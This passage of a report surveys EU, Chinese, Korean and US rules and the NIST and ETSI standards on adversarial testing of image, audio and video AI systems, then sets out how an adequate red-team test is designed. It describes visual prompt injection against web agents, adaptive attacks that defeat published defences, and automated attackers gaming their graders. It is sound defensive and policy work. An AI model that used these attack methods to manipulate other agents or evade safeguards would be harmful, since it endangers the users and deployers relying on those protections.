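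The Code does not bind companies that have not signed it, but they must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply with Article 55. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. The mention of modalities in Measure 3.2 is therefore best understood as a standard that the AI Office can use to assess companies, which would need a good reason to fall short of it.

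The chapter also covers models, not finished systems. Signatories have to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but a small company that connects the model to a customer's inbox has no duties under the chapter. It has none under Article 15 either, unless its product is high-risk. Much of the risk from instructions hidden in pictures arises in products like this company's.

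### A new ban that names images, video and audio

One EU rule names specific modalities. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

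The ban covers general image and video generators as well as "nudification" apps. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to produce such output. A provider also breaks it if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under a recital, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, which would include most jailbreaks.

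The articles do not mention adversarial testing, but a provider could hardly show that its safeguards withstand circumvention without having someone try to circumvent them. For image, video and audio generators, this may be a stronger practical reason for red teaming than Article 15, because it already applies, and to far more products.

The named modalities describe what the system produces, not what an attacker feeds into it, although the input will often be a photograph of the victim. Tests for child sexual abuse material could also produce illegal content. The European Union's recitals treat red teaming to check compliance as legitimate use where national law provides a "without right" defence, so a testing team that works in several countries would have to check the law in each.

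### When the duties apply

Most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

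The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the duties start, but the standards may not be ready by then.

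If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Once the provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the start date, later units with the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption suits security poorly because a product can become easier to attack without any change to its design when someone publishes a better attack. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could stay outside Article 15 for as long as its design remains the same, whatever researchers later learn about altered scans.

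Article 15 will not apply directly to some of the systems most exposed to physical attacks. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot's protection against a misleading printed sign will therefore depend on how the Commission words those requirements.

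The amendment did not change the wording of Article 55. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, Article 55 is therefore the main source of binding EU rules on adversarial testing, and the ban on intimate material is a second, indirect source.

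### Are the Act's terms too vague?

Nolte and colleagues make the most detailed case that Articles 15 and 55 are hard to apply. They point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems and an "adequate" one for general-purpose models. The two English words could mean different levels, but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both.

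Their most practical objection concerns measurement. Researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy under attack:

loss = accuracy on normal inputs − accuracy on altered inputs

The measured effect of an attack depends on which accuracy metric is used. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, and finds 48 of the tumours. An attacker then alters some scans so that it finds only eight. If its other answers stay the same, the share of correct answers falls by only four percentage points, because 40 more answers out of 1,000 are wrong, but the share of tumours it finds falls from 96% to 16%. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics but lets them choose which to use, so a provider could report the smaller loss. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this kind of "robustness hacking".

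They also identify two gaps. Article 15 requires organisational measures against accidents but only technical solutions against attacks, so it is unclear whether a provider must also train its staff or plan how to respond to attacks. Article 55 has no counterpart to Article 15's requirement on accidental failures, such as those caused by noisy or unfamiliar data.

Carey (2025) criticises the concept of systemic risk in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making it a flexible category. This affects testing because the duty to test a model adversarially covers only its systemic risks. Two providers with similar models could list different risks and test different things. The Code limits this variation by specifying four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;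 and harmful manipulation.

Defenders of the vague wording usually say it is deliberate, because harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail and are easier to revise than a statute. There is a good security argument for this. If legislators had listed the known image attacks in 2024, the list would already be out of date, and providers could have defended against those attacks and ignored new ones. Nolte and colleagues largely accept the approach. They read "appropriate" as an admission that no complex model can resist every attack, and most of their recommendations are for clearer standards and Commission guidelines.

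The reply works only if the standards are issued in time. The Commission originally asked for them by 30 April 2025, but more than a year later they were still missing, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If they are still missing in December 2027, providers will have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, and authorities will have to judge the results without an agreed test.

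Standards may also omit attacks that use altered pictures and recordings. The paragraph of Article 15 that requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. If adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues argue, that paragraph covers benchmarks for these attacks only through the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics".

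The amendment is a small example of how easily detailed rules can omit modalities. It adds an annex listing the kinds of AI that outside assessment bodies can apply to cover. The annex has separate codes for conventional machine learning on text, on signals and audio, and on images and video, but only one code for generative AI, whatever its inputs or outputs. An assessment body could therefore be approved for generative AI in general even if nearly all its experience were with text.

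### The United States: voluntary access before release

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The order disclaims any power to license models. Developers can still release a model if they decline to take part or if the model does badly in the government's tests.

The arrangement may still produce useful tests, because government specialists can examine a model before its public release. But it gives no one the right to require these tests, or to require that they include images or recordings. State laws add other duties, mainly on safety plans and incident reports.

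### China: a security assessment with fixed sample sizes

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

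A technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment. The provider, or a third party it hires, prepares at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 kinds of risk. These range from incitement against the state to discrimination and violations of privacy. The assessment then has several parts:

- People check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
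- Keyword software and a classification model each check at least 1,000 answers against the same threshold.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more harmless questions.

Assessors also check the training data, including a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of these must be acceptable. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 followed in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but providers that need the authorities to accept their filings have a strong incentive to follow it.

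These requirements are much more concrete than anything in the AI Act. With 1,000 random questions, the measured rate should usually be within about two percentage points of the rate for the whole question bank. The last test is also a sensible safeguard against models that pass by refusing almost everything.

The procedure has a serious weakness as a test of multimodal security, though. The Interim Measures name images, audio and video as outputs, but the sample sizes and thresholds in TC260-003 apply to the questions as a whole. If 100 of the 1,000 questions used pictures and the rest used only text, a model could answer every picture question unacceptably and still reach 90% by answering every text question well.

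The procedure is also better described as a large content test than as red teaming. It checks whether a model gives prohibited answers to a fixed bank of questions. It does not require testers to keep altering a picture or recording until the safeguards fail, as the strongest published attacks do.

### South Korea: risk assessment for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to developers of AI systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by the government that is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

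The article does not mention adversarial testing or any kind of input. A developer could reasonably include attacks through images and sound in its risk assessment, but the duty is less specific than the one in Article 55. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and transport, have separate duties that include risk management and human oversight, but these do not expressly require adversarial testing either.

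The Korean law does name sound, images and video in its labelling rules, which require companies to make clear when realistic content comes from AI. These labels don't stop an attacker from using a picture to manipulate a model. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

### Binding duties by jurisdiction and modality

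The table leaves out the EU's Code of Practice, because signing it is voluntary.

| Law | Who must act | What it requires | Images, sound or video | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resilience to attacks, with no express duty of adversarial testing | Not named; covered by interpretation | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
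| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, with documentation | Not named; covered by interpretation | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Providers of systems that could foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | Adequate safeguards, including against foreseeable circumvention | Images, video and audio named as outputs in the ban on intimate material | 2 December 2026 |
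| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing | Images, audio and video named as outputs | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Developers of systems above the computation threshold | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident monitoring | Not named; covered by interpretation | 22 January 2026 |
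| United States, order of 2 June 2026 | No one | Nothing binding; access before release is voluntary | No binding duty | No binding duty |

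## What do the standards and draft guidelines say about images, sound and video?

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves the engineering detail to standards, and in the United States most of it is in voluntary guidance. The most useful document for someone testing images or sound is a taxonomy of attacks that NIST published in March 2025. It explains how attacks work through each kind of input and why a defence built for one kind may fail against an attack that combines several. But it sets no pass-or-fail test, and it describes the testing of multimodal models as an open challenge. NIST's newer drafts and a European standard from ETSI call for testing and monitoring in general terms, so testers have to work out how to apply them to a photograph or a recording.

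### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems and gives them common names. It is a final publication for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It is voluntary and creates no legal duty or defence. Because it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, no company can strictly "comply" with it.

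The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the life-cycle stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Each kind of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for altered inputs that make a classifier err and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection.

These codes do not record the modality. Instructions hidden in a photograph have the same code as instructions hidden in a web page, so a company could truthfully report that it had tested for NISTAML.015 even if every test used text. A test report or contract that uses the codes therefore needs to state the modality as well.

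The document does discuss images, sound and video separately. Its image category includes lidar, radar and infrared, so testing only a vehicle's ordinary camera may leave out some of the vehicle's image input. For sound, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and Wagner in which software transcribes an altered recording, very similar to the original, as any text the attacker chooses. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish sparse video attacks, which alter a few frames, from dense ones, which alter all of them. A filter that inspects only a sample of frames could miss a sparse attack.

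Testers can use the examples of physical attacks as a rough list of conditions to cover. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed glasses frames, and road sign recognition with black and white stickers. Software that locates objects in a scene is harder to fool, because the attacker has to defeat it in several regions of the picture at different scales. Distance, angle and light also vary, so a single photograph of a sticker, taken from the front in good light, covers few of these conditions.

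### What the taxonomy says about multimodal models

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that redundant information across modalities does not necessarily protect a model when an attacker alters one of them. For example, a model may misidentify a dog in an altered picture even if the soundtrack contains barking. They cite some work that found redundancy did make models more resilient, but combining modalities and training on clean data does not seem to help by itself. Attackers can also alter several modalities at once, so Vassilev and colleagues consider defences that rely only on single-modality attacks unlikely to be robust.

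A system that accepts n modalities has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of input. One that accepts text and images has three (text alone, images alone, and both together), and one that also accepts sound and video has 15. The paper warns that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive as the combinations multiply. Thorough testing would also have to cover every combination.

Multimodal training data is another problem because the newest generative systems need large amounts of data for each modality. A dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers, so no single organisation controls all of it. Free tools now let artists alter their pictures to spoil them as training material, and the authors warn that malicious users could use the same tools against image datasets on a large scale.

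Their advice on testing defences is more definite. They recommend adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. The people who propose a defence should also try to break it themselves. Results from different papers are often impossible to compare, because the field lacks reliable benchmarks and researchers make different assumptions.

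They also explain why testing cannot prove a model is safe. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Testing can still prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. For high-stakes uses, though, they suggest organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

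NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance that divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the framework's 106 desired outcomes and add advice on AI where they see a need. The draft, also known as IR 8596, is for any organisation that uses AI, including those that buy all their AI systems. It has separate columns for securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Each entry has a proposed priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

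NIST warns that this early draft may change significantly. It published the draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists themes from a January meeting about the draft, including the need for a consistent taxonomy and ideas for guidance on specific risks.

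The draft treats adversarial input as a new class of vulnerability that organisations should identify, track and record, and gives this priority 1. According to the draft, even a small change to an AI system can introduce risks that nobody could have foreseen. Sometimes the only way to learn the effects of a change is to make it and test the result. This is a good reason to retest after changes, but the draft does not prescribe a method. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the profile offers references instead of specific instructions for achieving its outcomes.

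Megas and colleagues recommend logging an AI system's network traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI caused an event. If an application relies on an outside AI service, its logs should include the requests and responses. Organisations may also monitor inputs and outputs for signs of attack, such as adversarial inputs.

That last suggestion is hard to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr showing that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the attack, which is an unsolved problem. Monitoring should catch readable instructions in a picture more reliably than faint computed changes, so a log without alerts is weak evidence that nobody attacked the system.

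### The draft's advice on response and recovery

The respond and recover functions contain 21 outcomes. For 14 of them, the column on securing an organisation's own AI systems says that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The advice on the other seven is more specific:

- Coordinate with outside providers of AI services during an incident.
- Set criteria for triaging and validating reports of AI-related incidents.
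- Create new incident categories for attacks on AI.
- Obtain the expertise and tools to diagnose complex attacks such as adversarial input (priority 1).
- Keep records of dataset versions, training settings and training dates (priority 1).
- Plan for recovery steps that other software may not need, such as retraining a model.
- Consider whether the model's data caused the incident and needs to change.

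Some of the most useful advice is in the column on AI used for defence, where Megas and colleagues recommend preserving a system's inputs, outputs and chains of decisions, deciding in advance when to roll back an AI component, and quickly removing a compromised agent's privileges. This advice would also help a company whose ordinary assistant had followed instructions in a picture, but a company that read only the column on securing its own systems would miss it. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether it would be useful to provide the three columns separately. That would make the advice even easier to miss, unless NIST also copied it into the column on securing systems.

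According to the draft, recovery in simple cases means restoring data from a backup, updating software or changing passwords. Harder cases require a return to an older version of the model, and the hardest may require complete retraining. An older version helps if a poisoned update caused the incident, but an altered picture may work on that version too. The draft's section on protection acknowledges that previous models may share a weakness and that a more resistant replacement may be difficult to build.

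The tables on detection, response and recovery include manipulated sound and pictures only as deepfakes that deceive staff. The general term "adversarial input" covers an altered picture aimed at a model, but the tables do not specify what evidence to keep after such an attack. An organisation could take "preserve inputs" to mean keeping only the text its software extracted, which may not contain what misled the model.

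### NIST's control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as access limits and audit logs. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular kind of system. The project page for NIST's AI overlays, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, NIST had published only a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline for predictive AI (January 2026).

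The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

Predictive AI can include software that classifies scans or recognises faces, so the first outline is relevant to some image attacks. Assistants and agents that read screenshots are more exposed to hidden instructions, but guidance for them is left to later overlays. None of the five titles mentions a type of input. However, NIST plans to draw on AI 100-2, which would make it easy to add material on images, sound and video.

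### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

In late 2025, ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. According to HackerOne, it aligns closely with the UK's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, completed in January 2025. It applies to organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems and excludes purely academic research models.

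The standard uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An organisation has to meet the applicable "shall" clauses to claim conformity, but can claim it without following every "should". In HackerOne's summary, the requirements include:

- security testing before release
- repeated evaluation of models in use, with major updates treated as new releases
- logging and monitoring to support investigations and repairs

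The standard only encourages using independent testers with relevant expertise. HackerOne writes that organisations are "expected" to do several other things, including supplying patches where possible and planning for models that they cannot easily update. That wording does not show whether a clause says "shall" or "should", so a company that wants to claim conformity has to check each clause. HackerOne also sells security testing, so it has an interest in presenting the testing clauses as demanding.

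According to HackerOne, the standard expects operators to test a system again before they deploy it. A hospital that followed the standard would test the X-ray software it had bought, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not require.

The tests should cover how a system behaves under misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. HackerOne also highlights risks for continued testing: outputs that reveal training data, responses that give users unintended control, and changes in behaviour caused by poisoned or shifting data. All of these can arise through a picture or recording, but none is specific to one kind of input, so a company could test only typed prompts and argue that it had covered each risk.

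HackerOne suggests that companies retest after a new model version, a new tool, a major change to safeguards or a new agent workflow. A new kind of input also belongs on that list. If a company adds a microphone to a text assistant, it adds an encoder that nobody has attacked in that product, even if the language model stays the same.

HackerOne expected countries across the EU to adopt the standard nationally by late 2026, but national adoption does not make it compulsory.

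### The draft standard for the AI Act, and a Japanese guide

CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, develop the standards that support the AI Act, including a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282. This draft could matter much more to providers of high-risk systems than EN 304 223 because it is meant to support Article 15 of the Act. Its wording on adversarial examples will be especially important for multimodal systems, since Article 15 does not specify kinds of input.

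Japan's AI Safety Institute and Information-technology Promotion Agency produced *Securing AI Systems: A Guide to Known Attacks and Impacts* in 2025. As its title suggests, the guide is closer in purpose to NIST's taxonomy than to a test standard with requirements. Megas and colleagues list it among the works that informed their voluntary American draft, but this does not make it binding.

### Which documents give a tester something concrete?

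| Document | Status | What it asks for | Images, sound and video | Value for testing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Final, voluntary | Adaptive tests of defences | Discusses each one, and combined attacks | High for choosing attacks; sets no pass mark |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Tracking of vulnerabilities, monitoring, incident planning | Covered by the general term "adversarial input" | Low; more useful for organising a security programme |
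| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Adapted security controls, still to come | Not mentioned in the titles of the planned overlays | Little so far |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Testing before release and after major updates | Covered by general duties, as HackerOne describes them | Moderate for deciding when to test; low for deciding how |

EN 304 223 gives a company a reason and a schedule for testing, and the taxonomy in AI 100-2 helps it choose the attacks. Suppose a company sells an assistant that accepts typed text, photographs and speech. Under EN 304 223, it would test the assistant before release and after each major update. Using AI 100-2, the tester could go through the seven combinations of these inputs and decide for each whether the attacker knows the model's internals, knows part of them, or can only send queries.

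Neither document gives the figures a customer would need to compare products. Vassilev and colleagues do not prescribe a number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate, and HackerOne mentions neither in its account of the standard.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Once a harmonised standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a system a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, so omissions in the standard matter. Suppose the final cybersecurity standard required tests with adversarial examples but did not mention sound. A company selling a voice-based system could run the required tests only on its text input and claim the presumption. An authority might argue that the presumption does not extend to attacks through sound because the standard does not cover them, but it would have to win that argument. If the standard named sound,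 the company would have to test it before claiming the presumption.

Listed standards also affect who checks some products. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as remote face recognition, can choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant listed standards. Otherwise, an outside assessment body must examine it. Providers of some image-based systems therefore have a strong commercial reason to follow standards that are formally voluntary.

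In the United States, the main route is government purchasing. Federal agencies must already apply controls from SP 800-53 to their information systems, and companies that sell them cloud services usually go through FedRAMP, an authorisation programme based on the same controls. Once NIST finishes an overlay for AI, agencies could adopt it through these procedures, and suppliers would then have to meet its controls to win contracts. The overlays could therefore be more powerful than the Cyber AI Profile, even though they are less complete.

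Private customers can do the same by contract. Megas and colleagues suggest using their profile to communicate security expectations to people outside the organisation, which would include suppliers. If a supplier signs a contract that requires particular parts of the profile, it must follow them even though NIST describes them as voluntary.

A contract that requires "conformity with EN 304 223" makes the standard's "shall" provisions binding but leaves its "should" provisions as recommendations, so a customer who wants independent testers has to ask for them separately. Requiring "compliance with NIST AI 100-2" would achieve little, because the document is a taxonomy and contains almost no requirements. The customer could instead list the attack codes and modalities it wants tested. A contract that refers to the Cyber AI Profile should name the December 2025 draft, since a later version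 may differ.

A contract can also be more specific about modalities than any of these documents. A hospital buying software to read scans could require tests with altered scans before every major update, and ask for the results for each type of scanner. It would not have to wait for a standards committee to agree on wording that suits every industry. But only customers with enough expertise and bargaining power can get such terms, and a small clinic will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

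## What would an adequate adversarial test consist of?

In an adequate test, attackers who know the defences and can adjust to them target the whole product through every input an outsider can influence. If every attack fails, the testers report how high the true success rate could still be. Such testing is expensive because a fairly ordinary multimodal product can need tens of thousands of attempts in total to rule out even a 1% success rate for each kind of attack. That estimate assumes the attackers learn nothing from their failures.

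A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to handle claims. The assistant accepts text, photographs, voice recordings and videos, looks up policies, writes to customers and approves payments of up to €1,000.

### Defining the system, the attacker and the harm

Testers first need a description of everything between an attacker's input and a harmful result: encoders, transcription software, filters, backup models, tools and each tool's permissions. Anthropic's browser tests showed that testing the main model alone can miss most of the successful attacks.

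Such a test can also make a product look worse than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the attackers were after secrets, and a program can find a known secret in an answer much more easily than it can recognise a false insurance claim.

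Next, the testers list every place where an image, recording or video can enter the system. The claims assistant has five: the customer app, email attachments, web pages it opens, a portal for garages and doctors, and the archive of old claims. The archive is easy to forget because the insurer runs it, but a doctored photograph can sit there for months before the assistant opens it.

The list should also record which inputs each defence receives. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked web agents with pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in notices or security checks. The button's malicious address was in the page's code but not on the screen, so a detector that inspected only screenshots could not determine where the button led.

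The testers then state what the attacker knows, what they can access and how many tries they get. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers without access to the model's internals into those who can see its output probabilities and those who see only its outputs. Zhang and colleagues give a good example of the detail a reader needs. Their adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its weights. The attacker controls a pop-up and the page behind it, and gets at most ten rounds against the defended agent for each page. They exclude computed changes to pixels, so their results are not evidence about those changes.

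Finally, the testers choose the harms and define each one as an event they can observe. For the claims assistant, there might be six:

- paying a false claim
- sending one customer's data to someone else
- altering or deleting records
- misjudging damage in an altered photograph
- sending customers a fraudulent link
- giving dangerous instructions

The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues recorded separately whether an agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the attacker's aim, such as typing into a fake sign-in form. When a defence called SnapGuard protected an agent that saw only screenshots, fixed attacks succeeded in 76.7% of the relevant runs if success meant reaching the attacker's page, but in none if it meant interacting with the page.

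### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker keeps revising an attack to get past the defence, whereas a fixed attack stays the same. Fixed attacks need few resources and are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing versions of a product, but tests that rely on them can badly underestimate the risk.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows some of these results next to results for agents attacked through screenshots.

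| Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence (text) | 0% | 75% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, which runs each task twice and compares the actions (text) | 0% | 89% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Browser agent with SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Browser agent with DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | Zhang and colleagues |

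The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on fixed tests, because GPT-5 Mini got a perfect score with no added defence. The fixed test therefore could not have shown whether a defence helped.

SnapGuard scored well against fixed attacks partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which was set off by plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots. Once the attackers could change the background, most of the protection disappeared.

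The adaptive attacks on web agents succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all the defences. Most of the defences therefore added little protection, but this result doesn't reliably indicate how well the best commercial agents would resist such attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and about 90% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it when it had no defence.

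Other studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones on one small model, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on another was 11.5 points. None of these comparisons used sound or video.

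*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its adaptive search sometimes scored lower than a fixed attack, mostly against weak defences, because blunt commands worked better there than subtle ones. An adequate test therefore includes both adaptive and fixed attacks and reports the stronger result for each scenario.

### Human and automated attackers

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people, but people still find attacks that software misses. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios. Their search software succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

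The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the software had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the software beat the other two. It therefore performed about as well as a strong individual, but worse than the participants as a group.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) found that attacks devised by software succeeded about as often (78%) as attacks developed by people (75%). Combining the two worked best, although the paper gives both 82% and 86% as the success rate. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches did better on most challenges, especially those where systematic exploration helped, while people sometimes did better on challenges that needed a new idea.

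These studies are mostly about text. For the claims assistant, it would make sense to have software try many altered photographs and recordings, and to have people look for attacks that exploit how insurance works, such as a video that seems to show a claims manager approving a payment.

Public competitions are one way to recruit many testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3% of attempts. When the researchers reused a selected set of the attacks, most models failed nearly every scenario within ten queries. The average success rate understates the risk because it includes many poor attempts, while a real attacker can copy the effective ones.

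### Grading the results

Automatic graders can report more false successes than real ones. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a testing tool reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, typical pattern-matching graders detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a grader will flag about 330 answers, of which only 45 will be real successes.

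Where possible, testers should grade an attack by what the system did instead of what it said. For example, a payment record shows whether the claims assistant paid a false claim. When the harm is in the text itself, people should check every reported success and a random sample of reported failures, because a finding of no successful attacks is unreliable if the grader missed some.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit flaws in the grader. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo the string but showed little about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

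The report also needs an exact count of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Both figures are correct, so a company could report whichever suited it.

### How much does a clean result prove?

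Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a clean test, called the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

If 100 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

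The claims assistant has four input types, five entry points and six harms:

4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations

120 × 299 = 35,880 attempts

Even that is not quite enough, because if attacks truly succeeded 1% of the time on every combination, about six of the 120 would still show no successes by luck. Keeping the chance of even one such result below 5% would take 775 attempts per combination, or 93,000 in total.

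Testing only a few combinations saves money, but the results in *Beyond Text* suggest that it is risky to assume the rest are similar. Sped-up spoken requests about child sexual exploitation succeeded 63.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, far more often than most audio attacks on general harmful subjects. Success rates against the other two audio models stayed below 25% in this category. The gap is too large to ignore, although the exact figure is uncertain because the test used only 30 requests.

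A 1% rate is also less reassuring than it sounds. An attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

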